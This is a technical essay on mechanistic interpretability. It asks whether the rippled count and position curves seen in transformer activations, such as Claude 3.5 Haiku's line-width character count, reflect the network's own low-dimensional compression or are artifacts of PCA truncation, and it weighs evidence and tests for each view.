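# Rippled count and position curves in transformers: a property of the model or an artifact of projection

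## The rippled curves and how a truncated similarity pattern produces them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Inside the network, each token has a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, look for recognisable quantities in these lists. One quantity they find is a running count, such as the number of characters since the last line break or the number of tokens since the start of the text.

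When researchers average the network's internal vectors for each value of such a count and plot the averages in order, the points trace a smooth curve that twists and doubles back, a little like a helix. The similarity between two averages oscillates as the gap between their counts grows. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have vectors that point in partly opposite directions, and at still larger gaps the similarity rises again.

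These ripples have three possible explanations. The network may have compressed many counts into a few dimensions, which would bend the curve. The researchers' plotting method also compresses vectors into a few dimensions, and it can bend the curve even when the similarities between the original vectors don't oscillate. Or the curve may reflect regularities in the training text. Published accounts of how language models count rely on the shape of these curves, and a shape produced by the plotting would be poor evidence about the mechanism.

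### The line-breaking task

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed study. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, predicts when to start a new line.

A lot of the text that language models train on, such as source code, email archives and scanned court rulings, has a maximum line width. A model that predicts the next token in such text also has to predict the line breaks. The text doesn't come labeled with its line width or the number of characters in each token, so the model has to infer the width from the lines it has already seen.

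In one of the study's examples, lines have an implicit limit of 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but with its space it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the correct prediction is the word itself. To get both cases right, the model has to subtract the number of characters in the current line from the width of the previous lines and compare the remainder with the length of the next word.

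Gurnee and colleagues removed all the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that fitted within a fixed width. They did this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line of a text it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. So the model must hold some usable estimate of the character count, defined as the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token.

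### From activations to a curve

Researchers would look for that estimate in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single coordinate has a privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the layers' matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions and subspaces, and pay little attention to individual coordinates.

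A single residual-stream vector mixes everything the network has computed about a token, including its identity, its grammar and the topic of the passage. To isolate the count, Gurnee and colleagues took the vectors after layer 2 and averaged them over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one mean activation for each count from 1 to 150. Averaging tends to remove variation unrelated to the count, but it keeps anything that happens to vary with the count in the data set. For instance, a count of 148 can only come from text wrapped at 150 characters, so the averages at the high end also carry some information about wide lines. The count curve is the path through the 150 mean activations in order.

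A curve in thousands of dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the next step is principal component analysis, or PCA. PCA subtracts the average from the vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first few of these directions, called principal components, account for nearly all of the total variance, a plot of the vectors' coordinates along them loses little.

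In Haiku, six components accounted for 95% of the variance of the 150 mean vectors. The count curve looked like a helix along the first three and made a more complicated twist along the next three. Some of these are ripple directions, a term used here for directions along which the curve's coordinate reverses at least twice as the count rises from 1 to 150, for example by going up, down and up again.

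A network could in principle store a count much more simply, along a straight line, with a vector that moves a fixed distance in a fixed direction for every extra character. Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a regression that predicts the count from a single direction in Haiku's residual stream, and it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. This result is consistent with a nearly straight line, but also with a helix, because position rises steadily along a helix's axis and a probe restricted to that axis misses the winding.

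The oscillation showed up most clearly with a different kind of probe. Gurnee and colleagues treated each count as a separate category and trained a classifier with 150 outputs, one per count, each with its own vector of weights. They then measured each output's average response to tokens at every count. On a grid of outputs against counts, the strongest responses formed a thick diagonal band, whereas perfect detectors would have produced a thin one. The band widened towards higher counts, which fits the classifier's typical error of about five characters. There were also two faint extra bands on each side. The output for a given count responded most to that count, less and less to counts further away, and then, at a certain distance, began to respond a little more again.

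Researchers usually measure this kind of pattern with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the mean activations, the probe weights and the directions of ten "features" (found by a separate method that splits activations into sparse parts) all have the same kind of pattern, in which similarity falls below zero with distance and then rises again. They call it ringing, a signal-processing term for the oscillation around a sharp peak after a filter has removed its high frequencies.

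Models other than Haiku have similar curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied the same averaging and PCA to the open model Llama-3.1-8B and found a helix-like count curve, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes smooth, ordered curves in several other open models, though the curve was less coherent in GPT-2, which predicts line breaks poorly. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a related pair of curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for target lengths and positions in a string. The shape was also seen before the line-breaking work. Gurnee and colleagues credit Adam Yedidia with one of the earliest sightings, in 2023, in the vectors GPT-2 learns for token positions. Those vectors are model parameters, so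 finding the shape there required no averaging over text.

The curve is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one model or data set. But the ripples could still come from the analysis, which could produce the same distortion each time it is used.

### Why truncation makes a similarity pattern oscillate

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect ripples whenever a set of vectors has banded similarity, meaning that each value's vector resembles those of nearby values and is unrelated to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues make the argument for values arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that no value sits at an end.

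Suppose n values are arranged in a circle, each with a vector of length 1, and let f(d) be the cosine similarity between two vectors whose values are d steps apart. The similarities form a square table with one row and one column per value. Because similarity depends only on distance around the circle, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a symmetric circulant matrix are waves. To see why, take a cosine wave that completes k full cycles around the circle and multiply it by the matrix. Each row of the matrix replaces the wave's value at one point by a weighted sum of the values around that point, with the same weights everywhere and the same weights on both sides. Treating a wave in this way changes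 its height but leaves its frequency and position alone. The change in height is the eigenvalue:

λₖ = f(0) + f(1) cos(2πk/n) + f(2) cos(4πk/n) + … + f(n−1) cos(2πk(n−1)/n).

The sine and cosine waves of each frequency have the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors come in pairs. The exceptions are the constant vector (k = 0) and, when n is even, the vector that alternates in sign at every step. Adding up the waves, each weighted by its eigenvalue, recovers the original similarity. A narrow peak with flat zeros on either side needs many frequencies, which reinforce one another at the peak and cancel everywhere else.

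Now allow the vectors only a few dimensions. The best approximation to the table, in the sense of the smallest total squared error, keeps the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. For a single smooth-sided peak the largest eigenvalues belong to the slowest waves. If one keeps the constant and the K slowest pairs, the similarity at distance d becomes

(1/n) [λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2πd/n) + … + 2λ_K cos(2πKd/n)].

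A sum like this can equal zero at no more than 2K points on the circle. The original similarity was zero over almost the whole circle, but the truncated version lacks the fast waves that cancelled the slow ones, so it must move away from zero and back.

To illustrate the size of the effect, we can place 150 values on a circle and let similarity fall in a straight line from 1 at distance zero to 0 at ten steps, and stay at 0 beyond that. Vectors with 150 coordinates can produce this pattern. Each value's vector has the same positive number in ten successive coordinates, starting at the value's own place on the circle, and zeros elsewhere. Neighbouring values share nine of their ten nonzero coordinates, values five steps apart share five, and values ten or more steps apart share none. No two vectors have a negative similarity.

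The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix add up to 150. The largest is 10, for the constant. The next two are both 9.86, for the waves with one cycle, and the two after that are both 9.43, for the waves with two cycles. Together these five come to 48.58, or about 32% of the total. With φ standing for 2πd/150, the similarity that survives in these five dimensions, rescaled so that it again equals 1 at distance zero, is

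(10 + 19.71 cos φ + 18.87 cos 2φ) / 48.58.

| Steps apart | Original similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 44 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.19 |

Truncation makes the central band much wider, raising the similarity between values ten steps apart from 0 to 0.84. It also replaces the flat zeros with a trough near 44 steps and a second rise that peaks at 75, on the far side of the circle. These effects resemble the thick diagonal and the fainter bands away from it that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Haiku.

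The depth of the trough depends on how much the truncation discards. Here the next two eigenvalues are 8.76 each, only slightly smaller than the ones kept, so the cut falls in the middle of a long plateau of similar eigenvalues and the ringing is strong. If the similarity had fallen off gently, for example over half the circle, the fast waves would have contributed little, so removing them would have made little difference. PCA also subtracts the average first, which on the circle removes the constant term. This lowers the whole similarity curve, to −0.56 in the trough and −0.02 at the far side, but leaves the oscillation in place.

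Character counts start at 1 and, in this data set, stop at 150, so they do not form a circle. Haiku's band also widens as the count grows, so the rows of its similarity table are not exact copies and its principal components need not be pure waves. Pure waves are still a decent approximation. When Gurnee and colleagues described Haiku's count curve with sines and cosines instead of principal components, they lost at most 10% of the variance for the same number of directions.

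The example differs greatly from the model in how concentrated its variance is. Six principal components hold 95% of the variance of Haiku's mean vectors, but the first six hold only about 40% in the example, after PCA subtracts the average. Haiku's mean vectors are therefore not a ten-step band spread evenly over 150 dimensions. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that plotting creates the ripples, in which PCA discards most of the structure. It does not rule out milder versions, because a wider or smoother band would also concentrate its variance in a few components, and the last few per cent of the variance may include the small, fast waves that would have flattened the tails.

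### Who does the truncating

Gurnee and colleagues present the derivation as a description of what the model does. They suppose that one wants vectors in a low-dimensional space that approximate the ideal band "like the model does for character counts", and argue that a rippled curve is the best available compromise. But the algebra is the same whether the model or the analyst's projection drops the eigenvectors, so either can produce the same plot.

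In the first case, the network stores the counts as in the worked example, with banded similarity spread over many dimensions and no ringing. The rippled curve and ringing similarities appear only when a researcher computes the mean activations and keeps the top few principal components. In the second case, the network has only a few dimensions available for the count. Training has produced vectors that already lie in those dimensions and already ring, and the researcher's PCA only rotates them onto the plotted axes. If the network's compression matches the truncation, the plotted points are identical in both cases.

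The ripples exist even in the many-dimensional case. The principal components are directions in the residual stream, and the mean activations have coordinates along them that rise and fall as the count increases. But PCA can leave out other coordinates, whose faster oscillations cancel the slow ones in comparisons between full vectors. Any artifact would come from mistaking a few of these directions for the whole representation, and so concluding that the network represents counts 44 apart as partly opposite when in the full space they are unrelated.

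The derivation also does not explain why the similarity should be banded. A network might learn a band because it needs to tell neighbouring counts apart, or because tokens at nearby counts appear in similar contexts. In the second case, some of the curve's shape could come from the data, independently of truncation.

More pictures of the same kind will not distinguish these possibilities, since they would all produce the same picture. They differ in other ways that researchers can measure, and the dispute depends on four questions.

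To test whether the ripples exist before projection, one can compute the similarities between mean activations in the full residual stream, before PCA discards any components. If the network's representation resembles the worked example, these similarities should fall to zero and stay there, apart from noise. If the network itself has compressed the count, they should already oscillate.

The spacing of the ripples in a truncated picture depends on the window (the range of counts the researcher chose to include) and the number of components the researcher kept. In the worked example, which has 150 values on the circle and keeps five eigenvectors, the trough lies at 44 steps, although the underlying band is only ten steps wide. Doubling the circle to 300 values without changing the band moves the trough out to 87 steps. Keeping seven eigenvectors with the original 150 values moves it in to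 31. If the network had learned to pack the counts this way, training would have fixed the spacing, and restricting the window afterwards should not change it.

**Do attention heads use the ripples?** Attention heads move information from one token to another in a transformer. Each head has learned matrices, its QK map, that take the vectors at two tokens and produce a score for how strongly one should attend to the other. In Haiku, some heads attend to the previous line break when the current character count gets close to the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads. Their matrices are part of the trained model and don't depend on how anyone plots the data. If the matrices put substantial weight on the ripple directions, and this affects the score, the network is using those directions. If they rely only on directions along which the count rises steadily, the ripples could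 be real without the network using them.

To test whether the model's behaviour depends on the ripples, researchers can remove a direction from the activations (ablation), or replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input (patching), and see whether the model still breaks its lines in the right place. The six-dimensional subspace that holds Haiku's count curve contains the slow directions as well as the rippled ones, so deleting all of it could disrupt the line breaks even if the ripples contributed nothing. A test of the ripples has to change them while leaving the rest of the count intact.

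## The view that the ripples come from the analysis

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the published count curves are artifacts. The case has to be assembled from results about PCA, most of which come from other fields and don't involve language models. The closest to a direct criticism is a LessWrong post, *the purposeful drunkard*. Its author had seen people run PCA on a network's activations across layers and interpret the resulting curve as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The author later found that a random walk, which has no such behaviours, produces much the same curve. The post is about curves across layers, though, not across counts.

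Someone who holds this view can accept that the network keeps a count, as the probes show. They would argue that any smooth, ordered code for the count produces a rippled plot, so the ripples add nothing to what the probes already show.

### Waves from data that do not oscillate

The same problem occurs in neuroscience, where researchers use PCA to summarise recordings of many neurons over time and often find waves in the summaries. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that these waves can appear when nothing in the recordings oscillates. Either of two ordinary properties of data is enough to cause them. One is smoothness, which means that measurements close together in time or space resemble each other. The other is a shift, which means that the same signal arrives a little earlier in some recordings than in others.

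The same argument applies to a count curve, with the count in place of time and the coordinates of the residual stream in place of neurons. Suppose the curve's coordinate along the first principal component rises steadily with the count. A second coordinate that only rose or only fell would be correlated with the first. PCA makes the coordinates on different components uncorrelated, so the second has to turn round at least once. Later coordinates have to be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, so on a smooth curve they usually turn more often. This requires no special assumption about the data. If the similarity between the representations of two counts also depends only on how far apart the counts are, the turns become sine and cosine waves, as they did on the circle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) gives the same result for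 physical data, linking the components to Fourier waves for any system on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, compares PCA to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and drops the fast part. Many different signals have similar slow parts, so very different data sets can have nearly the same principal components. This weakens the argument that the count curves reflect the models because several models have curves of the same shape. The similarity is unlikely to be a fluke, but we would also expect it if the shape came from applying PCA to smooth data.

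*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post about such loops, describes an earlier case. In a 1994 book on human genetics, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic effects, which turned out to be what PCA generally produces from data of that kind.

The effect of shifts is easiest to see with a single bump. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works through the case. Every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a, so a single direction holds all the variance. Now let neuron i run ahead by a small time τ. To a first approximation its response becomes

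a z(t) + a τ z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bell. PCA now finds an extra component shaped roughly like that slope, which rises, falls below zero and comes back. That makes two reversals, enough for a ripple direction as defined for the count curve, and the data contain only one bump. The paper's authors found components like this in recordings from a working-memory task and judged them likely artifacts, because the neurons had come from different recording sessions.

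Haiku's count features look a lot like shifted bumps. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the ten features is active over one stretch of counts. On the word "called" in their aluminum example, a feature that fires from about 35 to 55 characters was active alongside one that fires from about 45 to 65. The bumps get wider towards the end of the line. No single feature's activity oscillates as the count rises. The shifts between the bumps are too large for the approximation with slopes, but overlapping bumps still have banded similarity, so PCA on the ten activity profiles would give waves anyway.

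Phantom oscillations have a recognisable signature, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower components hold more of the variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability paper that deals partly with networks trained on nuclear physics, describes this signature and uses it to defend its own plots, in which the vectors for proton numbers split into even and odd along the first two components. The defence is good because an even-odd split flips at every step, which is the fastest possible wave, and smoothness would never put that among the first components. The same defence doesn't work for the count curves, because Haiku's curve twists more in the later components than in the first three, which is roughly the order that smoothness would give.

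### Random walks and horseshoes

The plainest demonstration uses data with no structure beyond their order. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of two points (their cosine similarity multiplied by their lengths) then depends only on how many steps they share. For a long walk the eigenvectors approach waves. The coordinate of point t along component k is proportional to

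cos(πkt/n),

where n is the number of steps, and component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

So the first coordinate makes half a cycle over the whole walk, the second makes one cycle, and the third makes one and a half. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The proof is for very long walks in very many dimensions, but a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

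From the third component onwards, each of these coordinates reverses at least twice, so a random walk has ripple directions in the same sense as the count curve. Its variance is also concentrated in a few components: by the formula, the first holds 61% and the first six hold 91%. A walk that spreads its steps over thousands of dimensions therefore comes close to Haiku's 95% in six components, so that figure alone is not strong evidence that the network has packed its counts into a small space. Llama-3.1-8B's 96.8% in three components is further from a random walk, whose first three components hold 83%.

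Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made the comparison because researchers had been plotting the training of neural networks this way, following a network's parameters from step to step, and had noticed that two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift.

An ordinary random walk keeps getting further from its starting point, which makes it a poor model of a count code. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyze a better model, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each step includes a pull back towards the origin. In many dimensions, this walk reaches a certain distance from the origin and then wanders at that distance. The similarity between two points shrinks by the same factor with each step that separates them, which gives a band of similarity with a soft edge,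 and the eigenvectors are still waves.

*The Purposeful Drunkard* shows how the effect depends on dimension. Plotted along its first two components, a random walk in five dimensions still looks random. In 100 or 500 dimensions, the walk appears to follow a smooth path from one side of the plot to the other.

Statisticians call a related pattern the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analyzed 669 roll-call votes from the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two disagreed, compressed the large distances, and mapped 401 members with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances. The map contained two horseshoes, one for each party.

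Their explanation assumes that the members of a party stand at equal intervals along a line, and that similarity decays exponentially with distance. Such a similarity never goes negative and never rises again. The top two eigenvectors are nevertheless close to

sin 3.67(x − ½) and cos 6.39(x − ½),

where x is a member's place on the line, from 0 to 1. These waves complete 0.58 and 1.02 cycles, not far from the half cycle and full cycle of the random walk. Plotted against each other, they make a horseshoe.

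The order of the members along the horseshoe was real, and it mostly matched the ratings that a liberal advocacy group, Americans for Democratic Action, gave the same members based on 20 votes. The main exception was a set of relatively liberal Republicans, whom the map split into two groups because they had voted the liberal way on different bills. But the model has only one dimension within each party, so the second axis of the horseshoe can't represent a second political trait. If the count curves were read the same way, the order of the counts along the curve would be real, but the curve's twists would have no meaning.

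### The warning and the reply

Some interpretability researchers already take precautions against projection artifacts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Such a model can learn ridge regression, a general method that works for new rules, or memorise the limited set of rules in its training data. With an intermediate number of rules, the models first moved towards the general method and then turned towards memorisation. PCA on the models' outputs over training showed this change as a bend in the path.

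In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues warn that the components of a random walk trace Lissajous curves, so a turning point in such a plot isn't necessarily meaningful and ideally needs independent support. They had that support from a separate measurement of the models' error on rules from outside the training set. For the models in question, this error reached its minimum at about the point in training where the path turned.

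Some Lissajous shapes may still be informative, though, because PCA can respond to real stages in a process, as a commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* points out. If a network develops in stages, the first component tends to measure its progress, and the second component tends to turn in the middle of the development, which may be far from the middle of the elapsed time. The commenter had only a partial proof and asked readers to treat the idea with caution. If the idea is right, researchers can learn very little from the existence of a turning point, but they can still learn something from its location. For a count curve, they could check whether it turns at counts that matter for some other reason, such as where one count feature gives way to the next.

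Another commenter suggests a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the data to destroy their correlations, runs PCA on many shuffled copies, and checks whether the real eigenvalues are unusually large. This test wouldn't help much here because its null model, the shuffled data, isn't smooth. Any smooth code would pass, and nobody doubts that the count code is smooth. Repeating the analysis on new text has a similar weakness, because the new averages would be just as smooth. Shinn likewise found that ordinary cross-validation fails to detect phantom oscillations. A useful null model has to be as smooth as the real data but have no ringing of its own.

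### Four steps from the activations to the plot

The circle of 150 counts from the earlier example is a null model of this kind. Similarity falls from 1 to 0 over ten steps and stays there. None of the works above follows a count code through every step of the analysis, so the figures below for the circle are new calculations, not published results.

The researcher first averages the activations by true count, but the network has only an estimate of the count. If that estimate is often off by a few characters, the average for a count of 80 mixes the network's codes for 76, 79, 83 and so on. This blurs the curve and removes its fastest waves. Gurnee and colleagues take their probes' five-character error as a sign of noise in the network's own representation. If the network's errors are that large and normally distributed, blurring raises the share of variance in the top six components from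 40% to 74%. Errors of nine to ten characters would raise it to 95%. Blurring simplifies only the averages, while the code for each token remains as spread out as before. So a low-dimensional curve of averages is weak evidence that the network itself uses few dimensions.

However, averaging can't create ringing that isn't already in the original vectors. If no two of those vectors have a negative dot product, no two averages of them do either.

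Negative similarities can come from centring, the step in which PCA subtracts the overall average. Once the vectors add up to zero, some pairs must point in partly opposite directions. On the circle without blurring, centring lowers the similarity between counts ten or more steps apart from 0 to −0.07. Blurring makes the similarities more negative, because wider bands give the vectors more in common for centring to remove. With enough blurring to put 95% of the variance in six components, the similarity between distant counts is about −0.31. But as counts get further apart, similarity drops to a flat floor and doesn't rebound. If the unblurred counts lie on a line instead of a circle, the floor rises slightly over the last ten counts at each end but stays below zero.

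PCA then rotates the vectors onto its components. For smooth data, this separates the curve into waves, ordered from slowest to fastest. The researcher keeps the first few components and discards the rest. In this example, discarding components is the only step that can make similarity rise again after it has fallen.

The remaining choice is the window. In the random walk, component k has a wavelength of 2n/k, where n is the number of counts in the window. With a window of 150 counts, the first six wavelengths would be 300, 150, 100, 75, 60 and 50 characters. With a window of 300, they would all double, although the network would be the same. The spacing of the points within the window can also change the curves. Carroll and colleagues got noticeably different curves when they took checkpoints at equal intervals through training instead of concentrating them near the start.

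### What the view predicts and where it is weakest

If the analysis produces the ripples, the similarities between complete vectors should level off and stay level, and the wavelengths should grow in proportion to the window. A null model with the right smoothness should also reproduce the depth of the ripples, which is a stricter test than matching their general shape.

The view is weakest on the first prediction. PCA rotates the centred vectors and then drops some components. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so if the researcher keeps every component, the similarities are exactly those of the centred vectors, and PCA can't have added an oscillation to them.

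Waves along the principal components imply little about similarity. Every component of the random walk is a wave, but the dot products between its centred points fall steadily as two points move apart in either direction, because the waves cancel when added together. The artifact view can therefore explain a rippled curve in a plot of the top components, but not ringing in a table of similarities between complete vectors. Gurnee and colleagues report ringing in the similarities between mean activations, and if they computed these on the complete vectors, PCA did not contribute to it.

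Even when similarities are computed after projection, the projection can produce deep ripples only if it discards much of the variance, and the top six components of Haiku's curve leave out only 5%. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so if every count loses the same 5%, the discarded parts can shift a similarity by only about 0.05 in either direction.

In the blurred circle that reaches 95%, counts more than about 36 steps apart have similarities between −0.29 and −0.36 after the cut. These ripples are shallow and lie well below zero, while the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues report in Haiku climbs back above zero. Haiku's counts have two ends and a band that widens, and some counts may lose much more than 5% of their variance in the cut. A null model with those properties could ring more deeply than the circle does, but I expect it would be hard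 to get the similarities between distant counts back above zero.

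## The view that the network compresses the count and the ripples result

Gurnee and colleagues argue that Haiku itself compresses the count. On their account, the model has to distinguish 150 counts using only a few dimensions, and the best arrangement is a curve that bends as sharply as those dimensions allow. The ripples in the plots would then be bends in the stored curve.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

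Suppose a network stored the count along a straight line from the origin, in steps of length δ. It could tell 41 from 42 despite noise only if δ exceeded some threshold, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers don't work well with such a wide range of lengths. They also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before most layers read it, which makes vectors that differ only in length identical.

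Moving the line away from the origin helps a little, but a straight line of any length spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin. If the vectors at the two ends are twice as long as the one in the middle, the line spans 120 degrees, and neighbouring counts are about 1.3 degrees apart in the middle and 0.3 degrees apart at the ends.

At the other extreme, the vectors for the counts could all have the same length and be perpendicular to one another, which would take 150 dimensions. Networks can often share dimensions between features that are rarely active together, but Gurnee and colleagues note that the count is active almost all the time, which makes its dimensions harder to share. They add that perpendicular directions would work poorly when estimates are noisy, presumably because a model that counted 43 characters when there were 42 would produce a vector perpendicular to the correct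 one.

A curve in a few dimensions lies between these extremes. A plain circle in two dimensions keeps every vector the same length and puts neighbouring counts 2.4 degrees apart. Winding the curve round the circle three times would triple that angle, but counts 50 apart would then coincide. Combining several waves avoids this, because the fast waves separate neighbours and the slow waves separate counts that coincide on the fast ones. With three pairs of waves of equal size, completing one, two and three cycles over the range, neighbours are 5.2 degrees apart in six dimensions.

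Such a curve rings. With φ again standing for 2πd/150, the similarity between counts d steps apart is

(cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ) / 3.

The similarity between vectors falls to −0.44 at 31 steps, rises to just above zero at 53, and falls back to −0.33 at 75. It is computed on the complete vectors, without PCA.

Gurnee and colleagues also give a computational reason for the extra dimensions. When the count and the line width are each a single number, their product keeps growing as the count rises, so it doesn't mark the point where the line is nearly full. On a curve, a linear map can rotate the count so that its match with the width peaks at that point. A rotation needs only two dimensions, though, so the case for four or more depends on resolution.

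Before the line-breaking study, Chris Olah, one of its co-authors, suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a network might bend a simple curve in complicated ways to get the distances between its points right. He warned that the later principal components may be essential to those distances, even though it is tempting to dismiss them as noise when the curve looks clean in the first few. Gurnee and colleagues credit him with predicting ripples of this kind, which Liv Gorton then found in the curve-detecting features of an image model.

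If the range of counts determines how many dimensions a network needs, smaller ranges should need fewer. Haiku also represents the number of characters remaining on a line, and for values below 40, two components hold 92% of the variance. This is weak evidence, because a shorter stretch of any smooth curve is closer to flat. The vectors for token length fit the prediction less well, since they cover only lengths from 1 to 14 but three components hold just 70% of their variance. This may be because averages of token vectors contain a lot besides length.

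A comparison between two models is consistent with this view. Llama-3.1-8B's count curve needs about half as many components as Haiku's, and its count is harder to read. The best linear probe that Todd and colleagues trained on Llama explained 86% of the variance in the count, compared with 98.5% in Haiku. But the two research groups used different texts and ranges of counts, so this is weak evidence at most.

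### Points that attract and repel

The truncation derivation finds the best low-dimensional copy of a chosen similarity pattern. Gurnee and colleagues reached a similar result in a simulation that contains no eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on the unit sphere in six dimensions, which consists of all vectors of length 1 with six coordinates. The points have a fixed order that closes into a loop. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on each side in that order and repels all the others. They chose six neighbours per side to match the probes' error of about five characters. The points move under these forces, with some friction, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every small step.

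In the published formula, repulsion weakens with the square of the distance between two points, and its growth is limited at very short range. Attraction is inversely proportional to distance, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the points are in the order. The factor is 1 for immediate neighbours, ½ for second neighbours and 0 for third. It is negative for the fourth, fifth and sixth, so each point repels those neighbours, which contradicts the description in the text. This may be a misprint. If the simulation used the printed formula, the attraction reaches only two neighbours on each side, and the width no longer matches the probes' error.

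The points settle into a rippled curve. Their table of similarities has a thick diagonal band and two further rings, and a three-dimensional view of the curve twists much as Haiku's does. So points that lie in six dimensions can show ringing without being projected.

In the interactive version, narrowing the zone of attraction makes the curve bend and ring more. Adding dimensions has the same effect over the simulation's range of three to eight, because each extra dimension makes room for faster waves and so for more rings. The effect has to reverse eventually, because with enough dimensions little of the band is lost. In the circle of 150 counts with its ten-step band, 29 dimensions hold about 90% of the total, and leaving out the rest can't change any similarity by more than about 0.1. Ringing is therefore strongest at intermediate numbers of dimensions, where there are enough for several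 waves but too few to reproduce the band.

In three dimensions the points lie on an ordinary sphere. With a wide zone of attraction they form a great circle, like an equator. When the zone narrows, the circle is too short to keep distant points apart, so the curve lengthens by swinging towards one pole and then the other, twice on each trip round, like the seam on a baseball. The simulation easily gets stuck in three dimensions because a curve on a sphere tends to run into itself, so Gurnee and colleagues advise starting with a wide zone and narrowing it.

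They point out that Modell and colleagues had found the same shape in language-model representations of colours, dates and years of the twentieth century. Haiku's vectors for the row and column numbers of tables have it too. But all of these shapes appear in plots of three principal components, and PCA would produce something like a seam from any smooth code on a loop, with one cycle in the first two components and two cycles in the third. The simulation shows how points arrange themselves when they have only three dimensions, whereas a seam in a PCA plot may come from a representation with many more.

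### Ringing as interference between features

The same account works in terms of sparse features. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31, because the second adds the cosine of 72 degrees, or 0.31. The extra 0.31 is called interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

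Haiku has ten features for the count and about six dimensions to hold them. Ten directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions. If the features lie entirely within those six, the squared cosines between different features must average at least 0.074, which corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of 0.27, positive or negative. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the ten features might be perpendicular if the model had unlimited dimensions, and that squeezing them together produces both the thick diagonal and the fainter bands beside it. They call the ringing a kind of interference weight, an apparent connection between two features that exists only because they share dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explores these weights in small artificial networks.

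Some of the overlap probably helps. For most counts, two or three neighbouring features out of the ten are active, and the part that their vectors share strengthens the signal. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found similar helpful interference in a network that compressed lists of the words in a passage. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better in context than on its own, because related words contributed to it. For the count features, the wide diagonal could be helpful interference, while the outer rings would be an unhelpful side effect that the model can't avoid.

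This account doesn't add independent evidence for compression, though. The ten feature directions lie close to the count curve, and blending neighbouring ones reproduces it almost exactly, with slight kinks. If the curve rings, directions taken from points along it will ring too. Gurnee and colleagues found similar features and ringing in feature dictionaries of several sizes, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one dictionary alone, but all the dictionaries describe the same activations.

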